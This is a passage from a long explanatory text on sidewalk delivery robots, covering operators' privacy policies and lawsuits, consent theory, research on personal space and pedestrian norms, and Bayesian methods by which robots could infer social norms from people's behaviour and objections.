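The federal consent rules cover research "conducted or supported by any Federal department or agency" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). So a company that films a pavement at its own expense to improve its robots doesn't normally need a review board's approval. It must still follow privacy law, which varies widely from place to place.

In the United States, most of the relevant law is state law. California lets residents ask a company to show them or delete the personal information it holds on them. Serve Robotics states in its *Privacy Notice* (2026) that such state rights do not cover information it collects in public spaces. Yet it also lists the robots' video and audio among the personal information it collects, and mentions "enhanced verification" for requests about robot data, so a pedestrian who made a request could not be sure how the company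 would respond. The exclusion is Serve's own reading of the law, and a court might disagree.

Illinois has a stricter biometric data law, which generally requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* (Heather, 2026) reports that two men filed class actions in Chicago on 9 October 2026 against Serve and its competitor Coco. They allege that the robots' cameras and laser sensors measured their faces and hands as they collected their orders. According to Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026), the men also allege that the companies used the data to train AI and that Coco shared data with OpenAI. Both companies dispute the claims.

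The two men were customers, but the sensors are also on around people who aren't. If a court decided that ordinary navigation sensors collect face geometry, an operator might need a written release from everyone its robots passed in Illinois. Getting all those releases would be impossible, so the operator would have to change the sensors or what it does with their output.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers images of identifiable people even in public places, but consent is only one of the grounds for processing them. Starship Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2025) cites "legitimate interests" as the ground for incidental recordings of identifiable people. An operator that uses this ground must need the data for a legitimate purpose, and the interests and rights of the people in the images must not outweigh that purpose. The operator weighs these interests itself, at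 least until somebody objects or a regulator intervenes.

Operators differ widely in what they say they keep. The table also draws on the *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, and on Coco's *Privacy Policy* (2022), which may no longer match what Coco does.

| Operator | Sound | How long it keeps footage | Stated uses of footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship Technologies | Records none | Up to 30 days on the robot and 90 days for most uploaded images | Mapping, software testing, incident analysis, safety |
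| Serve Robotics | Records it | No fixed period; depends on legal claims, regulation and contracts | Navigation, security, evidence, training AI, modelling human movement |
| Robot.com | Keeps no recordings | As long as the purpose requires | Driving assistance, localisation, mapping |
| Coco | Not mentioned | No period given for video | Tracking, security, maintenance, quality checks |

Outsiders can't easily check these statements, but they can still learn from how they differ. Starship's robots work without recording sound, which makes it harder for a competitor to argue that a delivery robot has to record it. A limit on how long data is kept also means more when it is given in days. Uber promises on its *Data collection* page about self-driving cars to store data only as long as it needs to train and improve its models. Since a company can always train another model, that limit may never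 take effect.

Footage can also end up with the police. 404 Media's *Serve Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* describes an email in which a Serve employee sent a Los Angeles police officer a video file as evidence of an incident. Serve says it hands over robot data only in response to valid legal process.

### Whether going outside counts as consent

The usual defence of filming in the street is that people who go out in public accept being seen. Serve's notice makes a similar claim in its closing remarks: "As long as you interact with us, you are agreeing to this Privacy Notice". It is unclear whether someone who steps round a robot has interacted with Serve.

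In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that a man who merely travels on the highway tacitly consents to the country's government. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

Hume's reply applies well to pavements. Silence is a sign of consent only if people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without too much hardship. Someone whose front door opens onto a robot's route can avoid the robot only by staying in. Even people with a choice of streets can't plan a route that avoids a moving camera.

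US law on intentional wrongs such as battery and trespass recognises several weaker kinds of consent. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies these to robots. Most of its examples concern touching or obstructing people, so they apply to filming only by analogy.

*Actual consent* is a willingness in the person's own mind, which they may express or others may infer from their actions. *Apparent consent* exists when the other party reasonably but wrongly believes the person is willing, perhaps because of local custom. A man who shakes hands after a meeting can rely on apparent consent if he doesn't know that his colleague hates being touched. Even if city dwellers are used to cameras, an operator can't reasonably believe that people have agreed to something they don't know about, and most passers-by in Sydney walked past the robot without noticing it.

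*Presumed consent* means that a person hasn't agreed but would if asked, as when a stranger taps you on the shoulder to ask for directions. This is probably an operator's best argument, because some people do want to help. In Sydney, four participants said they had helped the robot partly because they thought it would learn from them. But the same people might accept a month of blurry video and refuse to let a company train AI on their voices, so whether consent can be presumed depends on what the operator proposes. A survey could test whether residents would agree, but even a large majority could not consent for a neighbour who would have said no.

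*Constructive consent* applies even when a person objects, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Sarathy and colleagues call it controversial. It covers only minor acts with a good social justification, so a coffee delivery probably wouldn't qualify.

Defenders of filming can reply that if people can't consent to a robot's camera by using the pavement, they can't consent to shop cameras or tourists' phones either, and few of us want to ban those. They can also point out that a robot has to see pedestrians to avoid them. Both replies are sound, but they justify filming on grounds other than consent. The safety argument also doesn't justify keeping footage, since a robot can steer round someone without storing a picture of her. A city might give permission on residents' behalf, which is a question for the later discussion of permits.

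Operators would do better to drop the claim of implied consent and accept conditions like the ethics board's. They would then have to show that the risk is small and that less identifiable data wouldn't be enough.

### Notice, opt-outs, less data and redress

Serve already does more for bystanders in Australia than it promises in its general notice. In an Australian addendum from September 2026, it says that each robot carries visible notices with a QR code and that microphones record only when particular events trigger them, and it gives an address for complaints. Different privacy laws probably explain much of this gap.

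Notices are cheap, but by the time someone is close enough to scan a code on a moving robot, the camera has already filmed them. A blind pedestrian is unlikely to find the code at all. Bu and colleagues suggest icons that show what happens to footage, much as the recycling symbol does for waste. The icons would answer a question people asked in New York, but they wouldn't give people a way to refuse.

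Opt-outs have the same problem as signed forms. To leave a particular person out of its recordings automatically, a robot would have to recognise her, so the operator would need to keep a record of her face or some other identifier. She could instead write to the operator afterwards with a time and place and ask it to delete the clip. Robot.com offers access and deletion to everyone, not only to residents of states that require it, but it first takes steps to verify who is asking. Deleting a clip also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

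Collecting less data is the most useful of these measures because it protects people who never notice the robot. Starship Technologies lists among its techniques low-resolution recordings and fixed cameras that show only knee level and below. According to its help page, *What can we help you with?*, remote assistants see only a lower-resolution feed that conceals identities.

From knee-level video without sound, a robot could learn how people step aside and how much room they leave, but it would miss the hard looks and muttered complaints that mark a broken norm. An operator could have the robot turn each reaction into a short label, such as "stepped back and spoke sharply", and then discard the recording. That would keep some of the evidence, but nobody could later check whether the label was right.

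In Australia, a person unhappy with Serve's answer can go to the national privacy regulator, and Starship points people to the authorities that take complaints in Estonia, the UK, Finland and Sweden. But to complain, a bystander has to know that she was filmed, by which company, and when. The men suing in Chicago had placed orders, which should help them show when they met the robots, but a woman who only walked past the same robots would have no such record.

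## Measuring the norms pedestrians already follow

Psychologists had been measuring how much room people leave one another for decades before anyone put a robot on a pavement. Engineers need numbers like these for route planners, but most of the figures describe how close one person may come to another. Those figures don't cover the norm against walking between two people who are talking, which concerns the space between the pair.

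### Four zones around one person

*Proxemics* is the study of how people use distance and space around one another. Its best-known scheme comes from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in 1966 drew on observations and interviews to divide the space around a person into four circular zones. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, give the boundaries as follows:

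- Intimate, up to 45 cm, for embracing or whispering
- Personal, from 45 to 120 cm, for dealings at arm's length
- Social, from 120 to 350 cm, for most conversation
- Public, beyond 350 cm, for addressing an audience

Hall said that these boundaries depended heavily on the culture and the individual, and later writers disagree about the numbers. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) ends the social zone at 210 cm, so its zone seems to cover only the nearer half of Hall's.

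The psychologist Robert Sommer, who pioneered research on personal space, wrote that the best way to find invisible boundaries is to "keep walking until somebody complains", a remark that Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) quote in *Invisible walls*. This is a fair description of the method. Researchers can measure the distance between two people with a tape, but personal space is subjective, as *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* points out, and they can confirm where it lies only from how people react after someone invades it. A delivery robot that used this method would annoy many people before it learned much, since most of them would move aside without complaining.

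### Country, age and sex

Sorokowska and colleagues avoided the annoyance by using a questionnaire. They showed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries a drawing of two figures on a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being the left-hand figure and marked where the other should stop for a comfortable conversation. On average, they placed a stranger 135.1 cm away, an acquaintance 91.7 cm and someone close to them 31.9 cm.

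Preferred distances differed significantly between countries, but the countries did not divide neatly into warm and distant ones. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reports that Romanians wanted more distance from strangers than any other nationality studied, yet were among the most willing to stand close to people they knew well. The Romanian sample had only 56 people, 48 of them women, so it should not be the basis for programming a robot for Bucharest.

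Hall had grouped southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as "contact" cultures that stand close, and North America, northern Europe and Asia as "noncontact" ones. Sorokowska and colleagues tested more specific explanations for the differences. They found that average temperature predicted the distances, while national development, population growth, parasites and favouritism towards one's own group did not. For each extra degree, people let strangers come about 0.8 cm closer, but they kept a greater distance from people they were emotionally close to.

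Age and sex mattered less. Women kept strangers about 3.7 cm further away than men did. Age made no reliable difference to the distance people kept from strangers, and it added about 0.08 cm a year to the distance they kept from acquaintances, or 4 cm over 50 years. A robot could hardly act on differences that small. The camera system that Terwilliger and colleagues used to track pedestrians, for example, had an average error of about 15 cm.

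Even the direction of the sex difference is in doubt. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies found that women prefer to stand closer than men do, and *Loneliness predicts a preference for larger interpersonal distance within intimate space* also reports that men wanted more distance than women.

Preferences can shift quickly, too. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred distances rose by 54% during the pandemic and increased in every country studied. People also reported touching others more often than before, which seems hard to reconcile with the first result and is a reason to be careful with what people say about their own use of space.

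The method also makes a large difference. In *An Investigation Into Interpersonal and Peripersonal Spaces of Chinese People*, the average comfortable distance from another person was 69.1 cm, about half the worldwide questionnaire average for strangers. All these figures are for people standing still, mostly with a conversation in mind, so they are weak evidence of how much room a pedestrian wants from a passing machine.

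### How close people let a robot come

Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *The Influence of Subjects’ Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones*, asked 28 adults at the University of Hertfordshire to walk as close as they found comfortable to a mechanical-looking robot, 1.1 metres tall. About 60% stopped in Hall's personal or social zone, as they might have with a person. The other 40% went closer than 45 cm, where Hall would expect only intimates. When the robot drove towards people instead, 38% let it come as close as its safety system allowed, which was 50 cm.

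Walters and colleagues suggest that this large minority did not see the robot as a social being. That may be right, but they estimated distances from video to the nearest 25 cm, which is coarse for judging who came within 45 cm. Comfortable distances also vary widely between people, ranging from 0.23 to 2.08 metres around the stationary receptionist robot in *Come Closer* (2023).

People in these two experiments approached a robot to deal with it, or imagined doing so, which makes them more like users than bystanders. Neggers and colleagues studied something closer to a bystander's experience. People stood still in a laboratory while a robot drove past in front of them, behind them, or to one side, and then rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The robot was humanoid for 20 people and a plain industrial vehicle for the other 21. Both moved slowly, at 0.35 metres per second.

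Comfort rose with distance and also depended on direction. The humanoid scored 5.47 on average when it passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. The gap was smaller for the industrial vehicle, 5.36 versus 4.87. Passing on the left or right scored about the same. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was going.

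The researchers summarised the ratings with a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

comfort = 1 + a₀ × (1 − e^(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the distance in centimetres between the centres of the robot and the person, a₀ is how far comfort can rise above the bottom of the scale, and σ controls how gradually comfort rises with distance. For the humanoid passing in front, a₀ was 6.15 and σ was 41.51. At 70 cm, d²/2σ² is 4,900/3,446, or about 1.42, and e^(−1.42) is about 0.24, so comfort is 1 + 6.15 × 0.76, or about 5.7. Behind the person, a₀ was 3.92 and σ was 35.65, so comfort at 70 cm is only 4.3.

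The curve for the back levels off at 1 + 3.92 = 4.92. It may not hold beyond the 90 cm that the team tested, but if it does, the humanoid would never be as welcome behind someone, at any distance, as it was 70 cm in front of them. Part of the discomfort seems to come from uncertainty, which distance alone doesn't remove.

Walking people, who can adjust their own path, gave somewhat higher ratings. In the first experiment of *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), 32 people walked along a corridor 2.2 metres wide while the humanoid came the other way. Comfort averaged 4.12 at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm. Beyond 90 cm, it did not increase significantly from one tested distance to the next. A score of 6, which the team admits is an arbitrary standard, corresponded to 80 cm between centres, or about 36 cm between the two bodies.

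The second experiment used an industrial robot at speeds up to 1.7 metres per second. People were generally less comfortable when the robot moved faster, and they liked it overtaking them (4.55) less than coming towards them (5.51), perhaps because they could not watch it approach from behind.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, tested even higher robot speeds. Thirty-two volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway, half with it moving at 1.4 metres per second and half at 2.8. Comfort on a five-point scale was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. It rose sharply with distance up to about half a metre, then levelled off. Distance and speed predicted comfort about equally well, though neither very strongly, and the projected time until a collision predicted it slightly better. Most of the volunteers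 were already familiar with mobile robots and trusted them more than average, so a less willing public might well want more room.

When the robot moves aside also matters. In a pilot for *Look Further* (2026), ten people in a corridor compared a robot that stopped short of them, one that kept to the side throughout, and one that started in the middle and then moved over. They generally rated stopping worst and preferred the robot that moved over. They found it uncomfortably close if it moved over at 6 metres, and some found it confusing at 10, so the developers settled on 8. The sample was very small, though, and the participants were imagining themselves as customers of the delivery service.

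### Invisible walls

A robot could not learn from any of these experiments to go around two people who are talking. Sociologists call the space between people engaged with each other an *interactional territory*, which others are expected not to cross. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how well pedestrians respect it in four field experiments with 4,911 people at the University of California, San Diego.

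In the first, between 2017 and 2019, two actors stood on busy campus paths. They looked at each other or at their phones, talked or kept silent, and stood 5 or 10 feet apart. The team filmed 2,319 pedestrians and analysed the 1,861 whose gender the coders could judge and who walked near enough for the actors to matter. An ethics board waived consent, partly because surveillance cameras were already in plain view on campus.

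The second experiment, in late 2023, varied which way the actors faced. Two women stood 10 feet apart, face to face, back to back, or each turned 45 degrees away from facing the other. For comparison, the team filmed the path with nobody standing there. They recorded 978 pedestrians and analysed the 686 who crossed the area.

The table gives the main results from both experiments as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the odds of a pedestrian walking between the actors were lower in the first situation than in the second.

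| First situation | Second situation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Actors look at each other | Actors look at their phones | 0.34 |
| Actors talk | Actors keep silent | 0.51 |
| Actors 5 feet apart | Actors 10 feet apart | 0.06 |
| Actors face to face | Actors turned 45 degrees away | 0.17 |
| Actors face to face | Actors back to back | 0.03 |
| Actors face to face | Nobody there | 0.016 |
| Pedestrian using a phone | Pedestrian not using a phone | 2.01 |

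Odds ratios are easy to misread, and even Terwilliger and colleagues often describe them as how "likely" people were to walk through. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 98% of pedestrians cross a spot when nobody is standing there, the odds are 98 to 2, or 49. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.016 for two people standing there face to face gives odds of 0.78, so about 44% would still walk through. The share of people who cross only roughly halves, even though the odds fall to about a sixtieth of what they were.

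Pedestrians seem to have combined several cues. Talking reduced the odds that they would walk between the actors when the actors were looking at their phones, but it made no significant difference when the actors were looking at each other, perhaps because eye contact was already a strong enough cue. When the actors stood at 45 degrees, the odds of walking through were about a thirteenth as high for people who approached them head-on as for those who came from behind. A robot with a good view of the actors' faces would therefore have better evidence than one that saw their backs, even though the people and the gap were the same.

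The third experiment is evidence against a simpler explanation, that people avoid stepping into anyone's line of sight, as many animals do. Terwilliger and colleagues filmed 1,515 pedestrians and analysed 874. A single actor stood in front of an information sign or a mural and looked either at it or at a phone. The odds of a pedestrian walking between the actor and the sign were 0.22 times as high when the actor was reading the sign as when the actor was looking at the phone. With the mural, the actor's gaze made no significant difference. If people were only avoiding a gaze, the mural should have had the same effect as the sign. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that a passer-by blocks small print completely but hardly interrupts someone looking at a large painting.

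The fourth experiment used chairs to test another possibility, that two people standing 5 feet apart are just an awkward obstacle. Ninety-nine students believed they were in a study of visual memory. They walked to a mural, tried to memorise it, and came back through an outdoor hallway. Some found two women facing each other across the entrance, 5 feet apart, some found two chairs in the same arrangement, and some found nothing. All 22 students who met the chairs walked between them, and all 26 who found the entrance empty walked through the same space. Only 6 of the 51 who met the women walked between them.

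The estimated odds of walking between the chairs were about 1,050 times as high as the odds of walking between the women. The 95% interval is very wide, from about 17 to about 18,000, because nobody went round the chairs, so the raw counts are more informative than the ratio. The counts are strong evidence that the students were responding to the women as people engaged with each other and not just to the width of the gap. The students changed course early, on average about 29 feet (nearly 9 metres) before they reached the women, though the distance varied enormously.

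### Copying, and whose space people cross

In the second experiment, the odds that a pedestrian broke the norm by walking between the actors were 2.77 times as high if someone else had done so in the previous five seconds. The analysis controlled for crowding and for the time within the hour, since students late for class might all be hurrying at once. But the team did not plant rule-breakers at random, so a shared cause could still explain part of the effect.

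One episode shows how quickly people can stop following a norm. On 7 December 2023, 22 people in a row went around the two silent, staring actors. Then a group of three walked between them. Of the next 19 people, 12 did the same according to the main text, and 15 according to the supplement. Nobody has tested whether a robot could have the same effect, but an operator should at least consider that if a robot drives between two people talking, others may follow.

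The results on gender are mixed. In the first experiment, the odds of walking between two women were 2.12 times those of walking between two men. In the third, where a lone man or woman stood before a sign or mural, the ratio was 1.01, which is almost no difference. The pooled ratio is 1.51. The other two experiments used only women as actors, so they can't test for this effect. The pedestrian's own gender made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. If the bias is real, a robot that learned from footage of walkers would pick it up along with the norm. Whether the robot should copy such a bias is discussed later, with bystanders and the agent's objective.

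These are the best available measurements of the norm in the opening example, but they come from one American campus and include only human passers-by. They also record avoidance, not disapproval. Because the actors were told to appear involved, the experiments do not show how real talkers would have reacted to a person or a robot walking through.

### Formations and passing sides

To apply this norm, a robot has to work out who is engaged with whom. The sociologist Adam Kendon called the arrangements people form when they talk *F-formations*, short for facing formations. People stand so that each has equal and direct access to a shared space in front of them. Two people may face each other or stand at a right angle, and a larger group tends to form a rough circle. Newcomers usually wait at the edge until the others move to make room.

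A robot should stay out of the shared space, whose position depends on which way people face as well as where they stand. Two people standing back to back at a bus stop may be as close together as two friends chatting, but they have no such space between them. A robot therefore needs to estimate orientation. According to Brown and colleagues, detecting a stationary group requires tracking people's lower bodies. The knee-level cameras some operators use for privacy are suited to this, although they would miss the mutual gaze that mattered so much in San Diego. Brown and colleagues also cite early experiments in which people in a group preferred a robot to approach from the side instead of the front, but those robots were meant to join or serve the group, while a delivery robot only needs to get past it.

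The side on which pedestrians pass each other seems simpler to determine. Marpally and colleagues say that people tend to keep right on walkways in the United States, Spain and Germany, and left in Singapore, Japan and India, but they treat this as common knowledge and do not measure it. The walking side generally matches the side people drive on, so a robot company could start with that and correct it for any station or shopping street where pedestrians do otherwise.

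Comfort ratings are a poor way to find this convention. In the corridor experiment by Neggers and colleagues, people were equally comfortable with the robot on either side, although the Dutch drive on the right. They were walking along a taped line, so they had no side to choose and nothing to coordinate. The second experiment did find a difference between sides, but the robot drifted about 15 cm to its left on each run, apparently because of a faulty wheel. The drift may explain the whole difference, because it brought the robot closer to people in the two cases they liked less, when it came towards them on their left and when it overtook them on their right. To learn which side people expect, a robot would do better to watch which way walkers move when they meet head-on.

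### Why one clearance doesn't fit every place

Reviews of robot navigation, such as *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, list personal zones as a standard requirement. The simplest way to meet it is to keep the robot a fixed distance from everyone, such as 120 cm, where Hall's personal zone ends.

That is often too much in a corridor. The humanoid in the Dutch experiments was 48 cm wide and participants' shoulders averaged about 41 cm in the earlier study, so the largest possible gap between them in a 220 cm corridor is 131 cm, with both touching the walls. On a 180 cm pavement it is 91 cm, so the robot could never pass anyone and would have to stop, which the people in the *Look Further* pilot liked least. The evidence supports a smaller gap, with the robot slowing down and moving over early, and taking more care when it approaches from behind.

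The same 120 cm clearance can be too little between people who are talking. The face-to-face actors in San Diego stood 10 feet (about 305 cm) apart, so a robot 48 cm wide could drive down the middle with roughly 128 cm to spare on each side and never enter anyone's personal zone. This would satisfy the clearance rule, but most people on that path would not have walked between the actors. Raising the clearance enough to prevent it would make the robot useless nearly everywhere else, so the planner needs a separate penalty for crossing the space between people who are engaged with each other.

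Queues need another rule, because people in line mostly face the back of the person in front and so have no shared space of the kind Kendon described. Brown and colleagues note that recognising a queue takes both orientation and spacing. It also helps to know that there is a counter at the end. Once the robot has recognised the queue, it should go round the end, even if someone reading the menu has left a two-metre gap in front of them.

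A fixed distance that works well on a quiet path can leave the robot with no route through a crowd. Marpally and colleagues give this as a likely cause of the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot stops because it predicts that no path is safe. People in a dense crowd accept much smaller gaps, and a stopped robot gets in their way. The robot could instead match the gaps that nearby walkers keep, which would adjust its clearance to the density without anyone having to set a number. But if it had also copied the route of the people just ahead, it would have learned within seconds to drive between the two women on that December day in San Diego.

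## Inferring a norm from behaviour and disapproval

*Norm inference* means estimating which norms hold in a place from what people do and how they react. It depends on telling norms apart from other causes of behaviour. Suppose a woman walks around two people who are talking on the pavement. She may be following a norm, she may dislike squeezing past strangers, or she may take that side every morning out of habit. A camera records the same detour in each case, so a robot that copies whoever is ahead of it may pick up preferences and habits as well as norms. It would do better to estimate why people act as they do.

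### Shared norms and private desires

Tan and Ong, whose cafeteria example came up earlier, propose that people infer norms by assuming that norms are shared while desires differ. One returned tray is weak evidence of a rule, because that diner may just like tidy tables. If five strangers all walk the length of the room to return their trays, a shared cause becomes more plausible than five separate tastes.

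Tan and Ong tested the idea on 200 Americans with two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and in the other, a walker drops some crumpled paper. In both, an onlooker either objects or says nothing. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act in these ways, depending on whether there was a norm and whether they had the relevant desire. Tan and Ong put those estimates into several Bayesian models and compared the output with what other participants concluded. Participants' belief in the norm fell after the breach and rose again if the onlooker objected.

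The best model let norms influence both what people want and what they do, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.939 with participants' judgments. A model with norms but no desires did badly on both stories. When the model had desires but no norms, it matched the best one on the tray story but did worse on the littering story (0.772 against 0.934), so the littering story is better evidence that people reason about norms at all. Many participants were sure that the norm existed before anything had happened, so their belief could not rise much.

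This scheme treats a personal habit like a desire, because it belongs to one person. The assumption helps less with causes that affect everyone but aren't norms. For example, if there is a puddle between the two people talking, everyone will walk around them, and a robot that hasn't detected the puddle will infer a rule against walking between them.

### Three detours and one breach

Suppose a robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to "do not walk between people talking" being a norm on a particular street. Suppose also that 90% of people would detour around a conversation if this were a norm, and that 30% would do so for other reasons if it weren't.

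Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that the norm exists divided by the chance that it doesn't. The starting odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each detour is three times as likely with the norm as without it (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so it triples the odds. Walking through is a seventh as likely with the norm as without it (0.1 ÷ 0.7), so each person who does so divides the odds by seven.

| What the robot sees | Odds that the norm exists | Belief |
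|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A first person detours | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| A second person detours | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| A third person detours | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| A fourth person walks through | 0.96 | 0.49 |

One breach reverses most of the increase in belief from three detours because the robot's model assigns breaches a low probability where the norm holds. In the San Diego hallway experiment, 45 of 51 students, close to 90%, went round the two women, but people may comply less on a wide, busy path. If only 60% detour where the norm holds, three detours raise the belief to 0.67 and the breach lowers it only to 0.53.

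The detours must also come from different people. Suppose people are consistent, so that without a norm 30% of them always detour. If the robot sees the same man go round talkers on three mornings, his personal preference would explain all three detours, so they count as one and the robot's belief in the norm rises only to 0.43. A robot that can't recognise individuals, perhaps for the privacy reasons already discussed, can't tell whether three detours came from one person or three.

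### Norm-augmented Markov games

The 90% and 30% above are assumptions. A robot that has to consider many possible norms in many situations needs a way to calculate such figures, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) provides one.

They start from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act step by step, their actions change the state of the world, and each agent collects its own rewards. They add norms. Each norm is a function that looks at what an agent has done so far and returns 1 for a violation or 0 for compliance. Every agent holds a degree of belief in each candidate norm and revises it after watching what the others do:

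new belief in a norm ∝ old belief × probability of the observed actions if the norm holds

To get that probability, the learner calculates Q, the long-run reward that each action would bring to an agent who follows the norm. It then assumes that the other agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q.

Suppose that going round two talkers reduces a walker's reward by 1, and breaking the norm, if it exists, reduces it by 3. Without the norm, the walker compares −1 for the detour with 0 for walking through, and detours with probability e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + e^0), or about 27%. With the norm, the walker compares −1 with −3, and the probability rises to about 88%. These are close to the figures in the worked example. If the detour were twice as long, the probabilities would be 12% and 73%, and each detour would multiply the odds that the norm exists by about six instead of three.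 A long detour is therefore stronger evidence of a norm than half a step to the side.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated orchard where agents eat apples, clean a river and have their own territories. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer initially gave each of the 68 candidate norms a low probability, then learned most of the five by watching for 300 steps. Earlier methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

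The newcomer was worst at learning a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed. After 300 steps, its belief in the duty was still only about 0.4.

It also learned many norms that didn't exist. A norm counted as accepted once the belief in it reached 0.95. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, and only 6% when the others followed just one norm. Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones, since the method updates each candidate separately and gives several similar rules credit for the same behaviour. Others were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so nobody ever moved about when it was that dirty, and the newcomer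 concluded that doing so was forbidden, which is the same problem as with the puddle. On a pavement, a robot that learned this way would probably break few real norms, but it might obey so many imaginary ones that it delivered the coffee late.

### When a detour is worth its cost

A robot doesn't need to be sure of a norm before it acts on it. In Oldenburg and Tan's framework, an agent subtracts an expected penalty from its ordinary reward:

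adjusted reward = ordinary reward − sum of (belief in the norm × cost of violating it), over the norms that the action breaks

For a single norm, this means a detour is worth making when the belief multiplied by the penalty for a violation is greater than the time the detour takes. Suppose the operator considers driving through a conversation as bad as a 20-second delay, and going round takes 6 seconds. The robot should go round whenever its belief is above 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. At the starting belief of 0.2, it would drive through. After seeing one person detour, it would go round, and it would still do so after the breach, when its belief is 0.49. If going round took 15 seconds, the cut-off would be 0.75, and the breach would make the robot switch from going round to driving through.

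The 20 seconds is the weight that the operator has given to other people's annoyance, and the later discussion of the agent's objective covers who should set it.

In their experiments, Oldenburg and Tan used two shortcuts in place of the full calculation. In one, an agent obeys only the norms it believes in strongly enough to meet a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a robot with a belief of 0.87 would drive between the talkers, however short the detour. In the other, called sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows them for ten steps and draws again. Sampling helps an agent explore, but a robot with a belief of 0.87 would ignore the norm about one time in eight, and its exploration would disturb the people talking.

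### When people copy each other

The worked example treated the three detours as independent, but the San Diego results suggest that pedestrians copy one another. If three people walk in a line and the last two follow the first, the robot has seen only one decision, and its belief should be 0.43 rather than 0.87.

Breaches can mislead the robot more. Suppose its belief in the norm is 0.87 when three friends walk together between the talkers. If the robot counts three independent breaches, it divides the odds by seven three times and its belief falls to about 0.02. If it counts the friends as one breach, its belief falls to 0.49.

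An engineer could have the robot count people who walk together as one observation and give less weight to anyone following a few seconds behind them. But a long run of breaches may mean that the norm has temporarily lapsed, as in the festival crowd described earlier. A robot that discounted the whole run as copying would keep taking detours that nobody expected any more.

Oldenburg and Tan's learner is vulnerable to this problem because it assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, as it was in one of their experiments, which put three learners together with no experienced agents and no established norms. Each learner tried out possible norms and took the others' trials as evidence, and the group converged on a shared set of rules, many of them useless. Several robots from one fleet could do the same on a quiet street,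 so a robot should probably not count other robots' behaviour as evidence.

### Compliance, objections and silence

Evidence from compliance is plentiful, but it doesn't easily show whether people are following a norm or acting for a practical reason, as when they walk around a puddle. Sanctions can distinguish the two, since nobody scolds a stranger for stepping in a puddle. But sanctions are rare where people behave well, and *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) starts from this problem.

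In one method, an observer watches what agents do, infers what each is trying to achieve, and plans other ways to achieve it. If a step appears in these alternatives but nobody ever takes it, it may be forbidden. In one example, a rule bans passing through London on any journey. An observer who knows that people can fly from Aberdeen to Paris via London, but never sees anyone do so, would add the ban to its list of candidate norms. The method assumes that the observer already knows the ordinary drawbacks of each route, such as potholes. With that knowledge, a robot could tell whether people avoid a route because of a norm or because of its physical condition.

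The basic version of the method discards a prohibition as soon as one person does the forbidden thing, so a single violation could remove a real norm. Oren and Meneguzzi add an extension to handle violations. The Bayesian update handles them more naturally, since a violation only lowers the belief that the norm exists.

An objection after a breach can restore the belief that a norm exists. Suppose that 20% of breaches draw an objection if the norm exists, and that 1% of people who walk through get one even if it doesn't, perhaps from somebody in a bad mood. In the worked example, the belief was 0.49 after the breach. An objection multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the belief to about 0.95. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, which lowers the belief only to 0.44. Silence is weak evidence here because most people wouldn't have said anything even if they minded.

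In other settings, silence is used as punishment. Wynn and colleagues had a small language model work on exam questions with two other models that followed a hidden rule, such as using a made-up word instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others withheld their reasoning and replied "No response." The newcomer could learn from this silence because it had reason to expect an answer to its question. A robot that drives past two people has no reason to expect a reply, so it can't draw the same conclusion from their silence.

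Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let simulated agents see every sanction in their group. Each agent had a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motive to punish as the group did. The agents developed norms. A delivery company could pool the reactions all its robots receive to train a similar classifier, though it would presumably leave out the motive to punish.

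### Learning from a reprimand

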